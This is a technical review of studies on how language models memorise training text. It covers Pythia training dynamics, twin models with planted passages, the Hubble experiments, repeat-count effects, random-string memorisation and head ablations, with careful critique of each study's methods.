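Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* by swapping labels. They gave checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, another openly released model family, examples in which positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. The models repeatedly switched between following the examples and following the usual meaning of the labels, even after training on trillions of tokens. On one set of film reviews, small models consistently followed the usual meaning, while large ones often followed the examples.

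These results look different from the single, lasting change in the character task. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which kind dominates. In a small experiment, continued training on selected data made the behaviour more stable. This supports the claim that the data play a role, but doesn't show that the circuits compete because capacity is limited.

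One likely reason for the difference is that a language model keeps encountering new things to copy during training. In the character task, the same 12,800 associations recur throughout training, so stored associations can eventually replace copying on every training example. Most passages in a language model's training data appear only a few times, and new documents contain new names. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a small model trained on a mixture of frequent pairs with a fixed partner and rare pairs that only in-context learning could solve. The frequent pairs delayed the induction head, and the delay grew as rare pairs became less common. In a language model, any fading of copying might therefore be limited to heavily repeated text such as software licences, while copying remains useful elsewhere.

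The character task also suggests another explanation for the weaker prefix matching that Hernandez and colleagues found. They proposed that memorised text displaces induction heads, but in the small transformer the second-layer heads remained and became part of a different strategy once their input changed. If repeated text has this effect in a language model, prefix-matching scores could fall even though the heads still copy from the context. Combining layers from different checkpoints, as Singh and colleagues did, could show whether the change is in the induction heads or in the earlier layers that feed them.

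## How Pythia models memorise duplicated and rare passages during training

Language models can reproduce some passages that occur only once or twice in their training data but fail to reproduce others that occur more often, so repeat count alone does not determine what they memorise. To explain this, Florian Eichin and colleagues estimated how individual training updates help or harm a model's predictions on particular passages in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (September 2026). They conclude that training on other data keeps eroding the model's memory of duplicated passages, so it needs to see them repeatedly, while it hardly forgets the rare passages it memorises. Their measurements fit this explanation but also a simpler one, that many of the rare passages were easy to predict from the start.

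### Four groups of 32 passages

Eichin and colleagues used the Pythia models trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile. Pythia models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all train on the same text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). Training takes 143,000 updates of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 300 billion tokens in total. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion tokens, so the models went through it about one and a half times. Deduplication removed documents that were nearly identical to others, but a passage can still recur in documents that otherwise differ.

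The study takes its two categories, recitation and recollection, from Prashanth and colleagues. In recitation, the model reproduces a memorised passage that occurs more than five times in the training data. In recollection, the passage occurs at most five times. Prashanth and colleagues chose this cut-off because the model's perplexity differed most between memorised and unmemorised passages at six occurrences. Their examples of recited text include a Bible verse that occurs 175 times and a much-cited legal ruling that occurs 86 times.

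For each model size, Eichin and colleagues drew 32 passages of 64 tokens for each of four groups:

| Group | Occurrences in the data | Final model reproduces it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than 5 | Yes |
| Recollected | 5 or fewer | Yes |
| Duplicated controls | More than 5 | No |
| Rare controls | 5 or fewer | No |

A passage counts as reproduced if it is k-extractable with k = 32. The analysis excludes code and passages with internal repeats, which a model can complete without having memorised them. The controls match the memorised passages only in whether they fall above or below the cut-off, so they may differ in topic, exact count and how predictable their wording is.

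Recollection is the less common kind, but its share grows with model size. In the counts from Prashanth and colleagues, it makes up 4.5% of memorised passages in the smallest model and 13.3% in the largest. (The paper prints 11.3% for the largest model, which doesn't match its own counts. The same slip produces a sudden late rise in the share of simple patterns, which the paper interprets as a possible breakthrough in learning templates.)

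### How one update changes the loss on one passage

Each update to the weights is a sum of components. Every training sequence in the batch contributes one, and two more come from momentum, which carries over earlier gradients, and from weight decay. Let $u$ be one of these components, which training subtracts from the weights, and let $\Phi$ be the gradient of the loss on the passage under study, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The component then changes the loss on that passage by

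$$I = -\,\Phi \cdot u = -\,\lVert \Phi \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \cos(\Phi, u).$$

The first factor is sensitivity, or how much the loss on the passage changes when the weights move. The second is the size of the update. The third is gradient alignment, which is 1 if the update lowers the loss as fast as possible, 0 if it has no effect on the loss, and −1 if it raises the loss as fast as possible. Averaging the gradient along the line makes the result exact, so the contributions of all components add up to the total change in loss.

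In this invented example, a model has two weights and a passage's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The three updates below all have length 0.1, and the gradient stays constant during each update.

| Update | Alignment | Change in loss | Effect on the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0) | 0.6 | −0.30 | Helpful |
| (0.08, −0.06) | 0 | 0 | Neutral |
| (0, −0.10) | −0.8 | +0.40 | Harmful |

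All three updates change the weights by the same amount. The neutral update may teach the model a lot about other text, but it doesn't change how well the model remembers this passage.

### The losses separate very early

In the 1-billion-parameter model, loss fell below that of the controls by update 256 for recited passages and by about update 1,000 for recollected passages, both within the first 1% of training. By update 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, nearly twice the rate for the controls. Exact extraction developed much more slowly, with almost half of the memorised passages extractable around halfway through training.

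A lag is expected because extraction requires 32 correct tokens in a row. If errors were independent, a model that got 80% of tokens right would complete fewer than one passage in a thousand. It would need to get 98% right to complete half of them.

Eichin and colleagues base their claim that memorisation develops alongside basic grammar partly on this early separation. But the model had probably not yet trained on most of these passages when their losses separated. After 1,000 updates, it had processed 2.1 billion tokens, about 1% of the deduplicated Pile. If copies are spread at random, a passage with five copies in the dataset has a 5% chance of having appeared by then. At update 256, a passage would need nearly 400 copies in the dataset to have appeared once on average.

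Exact copies of the passages therefore cannot explain most of the early gap. The memorised passages may use more common wording or exist in many slightly different versions. The study's classifier results support this. Until update 256, the classifier could tell memorised passages from controls with 67% to 69% accuracy, even though the model had processed only about a quarter of a percent of the data.

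Later training seems to add more memorised text than Eichin and colleagues suggest. They think it mostly refines and maintains memories formed early, but Prashanth and colleagues counted about 163,000 memorised passages in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model after 16% of training and 1.87 million at the end. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that memorised passages were spread evenly through that model's training data.

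### Why some passages might need duplicates

Eichin and colleagues tested how a passage affects its own loss by adding it to a training batch and measuring how well its contribution to the update aligned with its gradient. For most of training, this self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for both control groups.

Training on other text helped the recited passages up to update 128. From update 256 it began to harm them, and the harm grew until the end of training. For recollected passages and controls, the average alignment with other text stayed near zero. Weight decay also harmed recited passages, while its effect on recollected ones faded in the second half of training. Much of the harm occurred in the lowest layers, where the loss on memorised passages was also most sensitive to changes in the weights.

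From these measurements, they explain the need for duplicates as follows:

1. Each time a recited passage appears, the update lowers its loss strongly.
2. Between appearances, other text and weight decay push the loss back up.
3. The passage stays memorised only if it appears often enough to repair this damage.
4. Other updates barely affect a recollected passage, so a few appearances are enough.

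The opposing pull could equally result from memorisation. Training on many copies of a passage pushes its loss far below what the model could reach from general knowledge of language, so learning from other text tends to raise it again. The duplicated controls, which also occur more than five times, show no such pull. Duplication alone therefore doesn't seem to make the model prone to forgetting a passage, and the pull appears only once the model has memorised it.

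Self-alignment is also hard to interpret, because differences between the groups may partly reflect which weights their gradients involve, and not only how readily the model memorises the passages. With plain gradient descent and small steps, self-alignment would be close to 1 for every passage. It is lower here mainly because the Adam training algorithm divides each weight's gradient by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If the second weight in the example above usually had gradients eight times as large as the first weight's, the passage's own update would point along (3, 0.5) instead of (3, 4), and its self-alignment would be 0.72.

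### Are recollected passages really rare?

A passage may have few exact copies but many near-copies. Prashanth and colleagues' examples of recollected text include a Bible passage that occurs four times in that exact wording and a fragment of child-custody law that occurs twice. Other translations and court documents contain nearly the same words. Updates from those texts would count as "other data" in the decomposition and offset some of the forgetting.

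In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) go further and call memorisation from a few exposures an illusion. They trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages into categories from the attention patterns in three Pythia models. With the categories of Prashanth and colleagues, the networks scored only 64.7% on recollection, using a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases. The networks' lowest score was 89.0% with three other categories: passages the model could largely guess from the prompt, passages it had to recall, and passages it had not memorised.

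This suggests that recollected passages don't have a distinctive attention pattern. They could still differ in the MLP layers, which Dentan and colleagues did not examine and where Eichin and colleagues found the strongest self-alignment for memorised passages. There is also some evidence that near-matches don't explain why models memorise rare passages. Prashanth and colleagues found that models were no more likely to memorise rare passages with more near-matches, and sometimes less likely.

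Prashanth and colleagues found that, above five duplicates, a higher count hardly improved their predictions of which passages a model would memorise. Carlini and colleagues found that extraction kept rising up to 900 copies, as expected if frequent copies repair forgetting. The two results are compatible because Prashanth and colleagues also gave their predictor the model's perplexity on each passage. Extra copies lower perplexity, so perplexity may already capture most of their effect.

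### Simulated updates and missing optimiser data

The decomposition is exact for a real update, but Eichin and colleagues could not reconstruct the updates made during training, so they simulated a single update at each of 33 checkpoints. Each simulation used 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data plus the passages under study. The results describe the effects of these simulated updates, which may differ from those of the real ones.

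The published checkpoints also lack the optimiser's state. The study estimates one part of it, the typical size of each weight's gradients, from 256 further sequences, with an expected error of about 4% to 10%, but leaves out momentum. With Pythia's settings, Adam multiplies the current batch's gradient by 0.1 and the running average of earlier gradients by 0.9, so the simulation omits most of what would normally move the weights. That average comes almost entirely from other text, whose effect on memorised passages is central to the explanation.

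With 32 passages per group, a few unusual ones can shift an average. Eichin and colleagues also could not re-extract between 10% and 20% of the supposedly memorised passages. Only a small share of tokens differed, so they attribute the failures to small numerical differences between computers and question whether exact 32-token matching is a robust definition of memorisation.

The choice of controls may also matter, because they came from the end of the data, which the paper describes as unseen by every checkpoint except the last. This is hard to reconcile with one and a half passes through the data. But if the model did reach the rare controls only late in training, much of the gap in loss before then could be due to the model not having seen them yet.

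Researchers could test the explanation directly by no longer showing the model a recited passage partway through training and measuring whether the model forgets it faster than a recollected one. Planting passages in the training data would let them control when each one appears.

### Predicting which passages a model will memorise

Eichin and colleagues tested their explanation by using the measurements at one checkpoint to predict which passages would be extractable at the end of training. At update 10,000, a simple classifier that used only the loss was right for 84.4% of the 128 passages. Adding sensitivity, update size and the three alignments raised this to 90.6%, a gain of eight passages. Accuracy peaked at 96.1% by update 40,000. The extra measurements helped more in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where they raised accuracy at update 10,000 from 77.3% to 88.3%.

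Half of the passages in this test were memorised, but memorised passages are rare in the full training data. For the 1-billion-parameter model, about 0.7% of the passages checked were memorised, according to counts from Prashanth and colleagues. If the classifier kept its best accuracy on both memorised and unmemorised passages, about six of every seven that it flagged would be false alarms. Calculating the measurements for the whole data set would also take too much computing power.

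Biderman and colleagues attempted the harder task across the full data with a simpler method. They checked which passages a partly trained model could already reproduce. About 92% of the passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce after 16% of training were still memorised at the end. But these were only about half of the passages that the finished model memorised from the data seen by then. A passage memorised early is therefore likely to stay memorised, but failure to extract a passage early is weak evidence that the finished model won't memorise it. Small models are even less useful for predicting what a large model will memorise, since the 70-million-parameter model memorised under 20% of what the largest one did. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, still lists predicting which passages a model will memorise as an open problem.

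### Removing weights and attention heads

Eichin and colleagues also tried to remove memorised text from finished models. They estimated how much each weight had helped lower the loss on the 64 memorised passages, then set the highest-ranked weights to zero. They left the input embeddings unchanged because removing weights there harmed predictions on other text as much as on the memorised passages.

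In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing 0.02% of the eligible weights (about 160,000), chosen using estimates from the first 2,000 updates, was enough to bring extraction close to zero. With estimates from later in training, removing 0.002% was enough. The smaller ablations raised the loss on control passages by less than 0.1. However, the ablations were tested on the same 64 passages used to select the weights, so it is unclear how much other memorised text the model lost.

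Removing a single head worked almost as well in models with up to 1 billion parameters. Disabling one head in the first layer of the 1-billion-parameter model left only five recited passages and one recollected passage extractable, but it also raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25 nats. For comparison, halving the size of an 800-million-parameter model raised its loss by about 0.2 nats in the figures that Hernandez and colleagues used.

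Exact extraction exaggerates the damage done by an ablation. Suppose an ablation lowers a model's token accuracy on memorised passages from 99.5% to 93%. If errors are independent, the share of passages it can complete without a mistake falls from 85% to 10%.

The same search found no head with a comparable effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 16 heads per layer, compared with 8 in the 1-billion-parameter model, so each of its heads makes up a smaller share of the layer. But the 410-million-parameter model also has 16 heads per layer, so the number of heads can't fully explain the difference.

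In larger models, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed hundreds of heads at once. They attached a switch to each head and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text. They then compared the result with removing the same number of heads at random:

| Model | Heads removed | Passages extracted: before | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed | Perplexity: before | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed |
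|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

Removing random heads also stopped most extraction, but it ruined the models' predictions on Wikipedia text, while removing the chosen heads slightly improved them. However, perplexity was measured only on Wikipedia text, the same kind used to choose the heads. Removing those heads may have made the models worse at the licences, scripture and code that make up much of their memorised text.

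In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the top token's lead over the runner-up shrank much more on memorised passages than on others, which counts against a general decline. On memorised passages, the lead fell from 8.79 to 3.60 logits, so the top token went from about 6,600 times as likely as the runner-up to about 37 times. On other passages, it fell only from 2.01 to 1.86 logits. However, this lead measures the model's confidence, not whether its predictions were right.

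When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used a different benchmark to choose heads, they got a different set, and removing those heads also reduced extraction by more than half. They conclude that memorisation is distributed across many heads. The random-removal results for GPT-2-XL need checking, because the paper gives identical extraction counts for removing 729 and 558 heads.

### Is a component needed for recall where the text is stored?

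Disabling a component can stop a model from recalling a passage even if the wording is stored elsewhere, because the component might only carry information about the prompt to the layers that hold the text. The first-layer head that Eichin and colleagues found probably does something like this, since removing it affected almost all of the memorised passages, whatever they were about. The study doesn't identify what the head does, but it might be a previous-token head, which would help the model locate its position in a passage.

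Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), cited by Dentan and colleagues, also reduced extraction, but by switching off attention in the highest layers. Dentan and colleagues' own results link attention in the lower layers to passages that a model can guess, and attention in the top layers to those it has to recall. They studied only models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict the first-layer result in smaller models. But the first-layer head, the top layers and two different sets of scattered heads can't each hold the complete text. Either each holds part of it, or some of them do something else that recall requires.

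If memorised text remains in a model after an ablation, other methods may recover it. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that longer prompts or sampling might recover text from their pruned models, but they tested neither. Another approach would be to rank the weights separately for each passage. If zeroing the weights for one passage removed that passage and left other memorised text intact, those weights would be much more likely to store its wording.

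## Planted passages and random strings as tests of memorisation

Some of the memorised passages that Eichin and colleagues studied were probably easier to predict from the start than their controls. Any search for memorised text in a finished model has this problem, because the passages it finds can differ from the rest in more ways than how often they were repeated.

Researchers can isolate the effect of repetition by planting passages in the training data. They choose text that does not already occur there, decide at random how many times each passage will appear, and then train the model. Apart from chance differences, passages with 16 copies should differ from passages with none only in the number of copies. Suppose a model completes 9% of the passages with 16 copies and 1% of those it never trained on. The copies account for 8 percentage points, and the model could have completed the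 remaining 1% without training on them. Searching a finished model for memorised text could not separate these two effects.

### Twin models with and without a passage

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind on language models in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training each one twice on almost the same data. In one run, they replaced ordinary text with new passages at regular intervals, and the other run was a control without those passages.

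The 100 passages were each 256 tokens long and came from documents published after the Pile's cut-off date. None shared more than 50 characters with the Pile. Huang and colleagues also made a shuffled version of each passage, which had the same tokens but hardly any predictable order. They prompted the models with pieces of 8 to 64 tokens from anywhere in a passage and recorded the longest exact continuation, so the test also detected partial memorisation.

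To test the effect of a single exposure, the researchers put a passage into one batch and trained for 200 updates. The length of the longest continuation the model could reproduce peaked 25 to 100 updates after the exposure, probably because momentum kept applying the passage's gradient. With 128 sequences per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage at its peak and about 5 tokens of a shuffled one. A single exposure in Pythia's original training would have an even smaller effect, because its batches had eight times as many sequences, each about nine times as long, and its learning rate at that point was about half as high.

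Huang and colleagues also looked at text that the same model had memorised during its original training. About 94% of the memorised sequences in their sample occurred at least once per 5 million training sequences, which is about 20 times in the deduplicated Pile. (This is a rough figure, because they counted in a sample of about 10 million sequences, where such a passage would turn up only twice.)

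Huang and colleagues read the remaining 6%. About half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and a fifth were variants of more common text. The rest were number sequences, repeating patterns and combinations of frequent phrases. Checkpoints saved before a passage first appeared in training could often produce it or something close to it. They concluded that memorising a passage word for word after one exposure is probably an illusion in models of this size.

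### Later checkpoints memorise more

Huang and colleagues then continued training from checkpoints saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 updates, repeatedly planting passages in the data. Models that started from later checkpoints memorised longer stretches of these passages. The data and learning rate were the same for every checkpoint, so the difference must come from what the model had already learned.

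One explanation is that a better language model has less to store, because it can already predict more of the passage. Ordinary passages were indeed easier to memorise than shuffled ones in all but one case. But later checkpoints also memorised longer stretches of shuffled text, so the models may have become better at storing text in general.

*Position* cites a study by Duan and colleagues (2024) in which models took in new text most readily between 10% and 20% of the way through training. This is compatible with the result from Huang and colleagues, who could have missed a peak between their checkpoints at about 0.7%, 7% and 56% of Pythia's training.

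### Swapping states between the twins

Huang and colleagues also used the twin models to test which computations depend on having trained on a passage. They gave both models the same prompt, copied an internal state from the model that had memorised the passage into the control, and checked whether the control then produced the memorised token.

In this invented example, the planted passage contains "the ferry to Ostrey leaves from the copper pier". After "leaves from the", the model that memorised it predicts "copper", while the control predicts "harbour". To test the MLP in layer 6, researchers compare three swaps:

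1. **Around the MLP:** they copy the memorising model's states into the control, but the control's MLP still works from its own input.
2. **MLP input:** they also give the control's MLP the memorising model's input, and the control's own weights compute the output.
3. **MLP output:** they copy the memorising model's MLP output as well, so the control's MLP plays no part.

Suppose that, over many prompts, these swaps make the control produce the memorised token 10%, 34% and 50% of the time. The share of the layer's contribution that the control's weights can reproduce is

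$$R = \frac{p_{\text{input}} - p_{\text{around}}}{p_{\text{output}} - p_{\text{around}}} = \frac{34 - 10}{50 - 10} = 0.6.$$

An MLP that never trained on the passage would therefore do 60% of this layer's work in recalling the next token.

Huang and colleagues ran this test on about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised sequences in a 160-million-parameter model. They excluded the quarter of the tokens that the control could already predict without any swap. $R$ was above 0.5 for most attention and MLP layers. It fell to about 0.3 in a few low layers, which they think are likely to store information about the passages. Much of the processing that turns a memory into the next word is therefore the same as for any other text.

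This doesn't mean that general language ability supplies more than half of the memory. The test covers one layer at a time, and the copied state already contains whatever the earlier layers retrieved. If the first three layers supplied everything specific to the passage, $R$ could be close to 1 in every layer above them. The twins also started from the same checkpoint and trained on nearly the same text, so most of their weights are probably very similar.

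The swaps rarely produced more than one or two memorised tokens, and almost never four. Copying the final layer's state into the control gave the right next token 85% of the time, so the two models' states were compatible. But the control then had to continue with its own weights, and it stopped reproducing the passage. No single state contained the whole text, so the memorising model must retrieve more of it as it generates.

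This makes memorised text hard to remove. Huang and colleagues tested three published removal methods on a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters. After two of them, the model still completed 22% of the passages when given the original prompts. With about a thousand altered prompts per passage, the share rose to 56%. Some of these prompts replaced words with similar ones, while others started later or included up to 20 tokens of the answer, which makes the test easier. Even so, testing with one fixed prompt clearly overstates how much a method has removed.

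### Dilution and forgetting in Hubble

Huang and colleagues planted passages only during short stretches of extra training, whereas *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted text throughout entire pretraining runs. Its main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, and each has a twin trained without the planted text. The planted material included book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies and test questions, randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the models trained on them did no worse than their twins on general benchmarks.

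At the same repeat count, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly every task when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on the smaller corpus. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. A passage with 256 copies appears about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 2 billion in the larger one. With longer gaps, the model trains on more other text between copies, which can undo more of what it has learned about the passage. This fits the pull from other training data that Eichin and colleagues measured in recited passages.

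To test forgetting directly, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models and planted the text during only one half or one quarter of the run. When the text appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised it. Intermediate checkpoints showed that the model could lose memorised text once the copies stopped. When the copies appeared only in the last quarter, the final model had memorised more than a model that received them throughout the run. Copies confined to one quarter are also closer together, but the spacing was the same in the first and last quarters, so the difference between those two models must come from timing.

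Planted texts with the lowest repeat counts have only slightly lower loss than texts the model never trained on. The table below covers the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each value is the chance that a randomly chosen planted text has a lower loss than one the model never trained on, so 0.5 means the loss does not distinguish between the two.

| Planted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
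|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from less popular books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

It takes more copies of a passage to make a model reproduce it exactly than to change its loss detectably. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on that passage, but exact continuation improved only at 16 copies. A single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the test sets, perhaps because choosing between a few answers requires only a small shift in probability.

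Wei and colleagues also trained a model on paraphrases of each biography. At 8 billion parameters and high repeat counts, it was better at recalling personal details from the name alone than a model trained on exact copies.

### Repeat counts from 1 to 128

The repeat counts in *Hubble* rise fourfold at each step. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) used a finer series in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*. They divided 33,720 book excerpts into 12 equal groups and showed each group between 1 and 128 times, within training runs of about 103 billion tokens. They balanced the groups by how well a model not trained on books could predict the excerpts.

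They trained two 3-billion-parameter models. One processed all text from left to right. The other also learned to fill in the middle, a common way to prepare models for tasks such as completing code inside an existing file. This training cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle piece to the end, so the model predicts it from the text on both sides. Each repeat of an excerpt was cut at new points.

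In the main test, the models read 100 tokens and had to continue with the next 32. A continuation counted as extractable if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 0.81 per token. The left-to-right model met this standard for 3,279 of about 337,000 continuations (about 1.0%), and the fill-in-the-middle model for 2,230 (about 0.7%).

In the left-to-right model, each additional repeat increased extraction less than the one before, in line with the logarithmic trend Carlini and colleagues found. In the other model, extraction rose more slowly at first but roughly linearly, and was slightly higher than in the left-to-right model at 128 repeats. Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that identical repeats strengthen one long continuation, while the model learns many overlapping parts of it from repeats with new cuts. Consistent with this, the left-to-right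 model kept its lead for longer when the target was 50 tokens instead of 20.

Two choices by Von Arx and Dieudonné kept the overall extraction rate low, so that rate alone makes even 128 repeats look ineffective. They selected the least predictable excerpt from each book and tested randomly chosen positions within it. Both models reproduced the opening of an excerpt much better than later parts. This may be because a 100-token prompt from the start of an excerpt contains all the text that preceded the continuation in training, whereas a prompt from later in the excerpt leaves out much of it.

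### Strings that no model can guess

With ordinary language, it is hard to tell how much a model has memorised and how much it has inferred. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, avoided this problem by training models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each. Each bit was equivalent to a coin flip, so a model could predict a string only by memorising it.

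The probability of drawing the string with rank $k$ was proportional to $1/k$. Over 200,000 updates of 256 strings each, the most common string would appear about 4.2 million times and the rarest about 42 times.

Nguyen and colleagues counted a string as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model can't recall a string until it has read enough of it to recognise which string it is. If all 100,000 strings were equally common, recognition would take about 17 bits. Even a model that had memorised every string perfectly would guess about half of those bits wrong and score only about 91%.

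The number of memorised strings rose in proportion to the number of parameters. Models with 12 layers memorised about one string per 100 parameters, and models with one attention layer and a three-layer MLP memorised about one per 200. At 100 bits per string, they stored about 1 and 0.5 bits per parameter respectively. A 12-layer model with 5 million parameters would hold about 50,000 strings.

These figures give some support to the capacity explanation of the peak in test loss that Hernandez and colleagues found. At the worst repeat count, memorising the repeated pool would take about 0.36 bits per parameter in their 800-million-parameter model. That is about a third of the model's capacity if it can store 1 bit per parameter, and over two thirds if it can store 0.5. However, Nguyen and colleagues cite other studies that found capacities of a few bits per parameter. At 3 bits, the pool would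 use only about an eighth of the model's capacity.

### Faster memorisation after practice

The models memorised rare strings after fewer presentations than common ones. Rare strings came up less often, so the models usually memorised them later in training. From this, Nguyen and colleagues infer that the models became better at memorising during training, and call this meta-memorisation.

The number of presentations before a model memorised the string with rank $k$ followed

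$$n_k \propto k^{-\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ about 0.7 for 12-layer models and 0.85 for one-layer models. To turn this into a rate of memorisation, suppose that one presentation at training time $t$ stores $r(t) \propto t^{\beta}$ bits. By time $\tau$, the bits stored for a string add up to its probability multiplied by the sum of $r$ so far, or roughly $\tau^{\beta+1}/k$. The model has memorised the string when this reaches 100 bits, so $\tau^{\beta+1}$ must grow in proportion to $k$. The number of presentations by then is proportional to $\tau/k$, which means that $\tau \propto k^{1-\alpha}$. Together, these give

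$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

or about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer ones.

For example, if a string appears a tenth as often, a 12-layer model takes about twice as much training to memorise it, but only a fifth as many presentations. Doubling the training time has made each presentation about five times as effective.

A single delay at the start could produce a similar pattern. If the model couldn't memorise anything until its attention heads had formed, it would see the common strings many times before then. Zucchet and colleagues describe such a plateau in their toy model. The power law alone therefore doesn't show that practice keeps making the model faster at memorising.

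A further experiment shows that earlier training does help models memorise new strings. After 40,000 updates, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. In the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, some of the new strings passed 90% accuracy after a single presentation. Luck can't explain this, since the chance of guessing at least 90 of 100 random bits is less than one in $10^{16}$. But most strings needed more presentations.

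The models forgot the first set of strings while learning the second, though the largest one-layer model may have had room for both. If the estimate of 0.5 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model could store about 285,000 strings, more than the two sets combined.

### Storage in the MLPs, with a cue from attention

Nguyen and colleagues used the same change of data to find where one-layer models store the strings. They saved the weights just before the change and after 40,000 updates on the new set. They combined the old MLP with the new attention weights and tested this hybrid on the old strings, without further training.

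The fully trained model had forgotten the old strings, but the hybrid predicted them better than chance. Only the hybrid's MLP came from before the change, so the MLP must hold information about particular strings. The old MLP could still use input from the new attention weights, even though those weights had been trained on different strings.

Attention seems to supply a cue that identifies the string, and the MLP uses it to recall the next bit. Many heads read from fixed positions. A head that always reads bits 3, 8 and 11, for example, gives the MLP the same cue whether the model has reached bit 40 or bit 90. Using the attention output, a simple classifier was more than 80% accurate at identifying which of 1,000 new strings the model was reading, even early in training. Its accuracy was well under 50% when it used the MLP's output instead.

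This division of work can also explain why practice helps. A new string needs new associations in the MLP, but the heads that provide the cue are already in place. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues copied a model at different points in training, froze each copy's attention weights and trained only the MLPs on new strings. The copies learned the new strings better when their attention output made strings easier to tell apart.

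Huang and colleagues had found something similar in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. When they froze the attention weights and planted a passage every 10,000 sequences, the model still memorised about 40 tokens, 80% of the length it memorised with all weights trainable. They concluded that memorisation requires changes to the MLPs, while a model can largely reuse its existing attention patterns. However, the MLPs have about twice as many weights as the attention heads, which gives them an advantage in this comparison. When passages appeared only every 50,000 sequences, training the MLPs alone was not enough.

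If attention supplies the cue, the passages that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suppressed by pruning heads may still be stored in the MLPs. But the hybrid test doesn't settle where language models store passages. It used meaningless strings and models with a single attention layer, and the hybrid's above-chance accuracy doesn't rule out some storage in attention.

### How many repeats does memorisation need?

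The experiments give answers ranging from one repeat to dozens, partly because they count different things as memorisation.

| Experiment | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Longest exact continuation | About 12 tokens after one exposure |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Lower loss on Wikipedia passages | Detectable at 4 copies |
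| Wei and colleagues | The same model | Exact continuation of those passages | Detectable at 16 copies |
| Nguyen and colleagues | One attention layer, 57 million parameters | 90% of bits in a random string | One presentation for some strings, after practice |

*Position* treats the results from Huang and colleagues and from *Hubble* as both showing that verbatim memorisation takes substantial repetition. This claim is well supported for exact continuation in language models. The rare passages that Pythia models reproduce don't refute it, since near-copies or predictable wording may have helped. But the claim doesn't extend to weaker traces of memorisation, because one copy of a test question can change a model's answers.

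Training conditions are a more likely explanation than string size for the one-shot result with random strings. Nguyen and colleagues trained their models only to memorise strings of one kind, at ten times the learning rate that Huang and colleagues used in their single-exposure test. A language model has to learn a passage while most of each update comes from other text. The difference in size is much smaller. Each string contains 100 bits, and at a loss of 2.0 nats per token, 32 tokens of ordinary text contain about 92 bits that a model can't predict.

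The effect of repetition also depends on the stage of training. Huang and colleagues found that the same number of repeats had more effect on a later checkpoint, and in *Hubble*, models retained text from the last quarter of training but not from the first. A repeat count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the copies appeared and how much other text came between and after them.

### Do larger models need fewer repeats?

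All four planting experiments suggest that larger models memorise more of what is repeated in their training data. *Hubble* provides the best evidence from language models, because it trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on the same text with the same planted copies. The larger model memorised more at the same repeat count on every task, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies.

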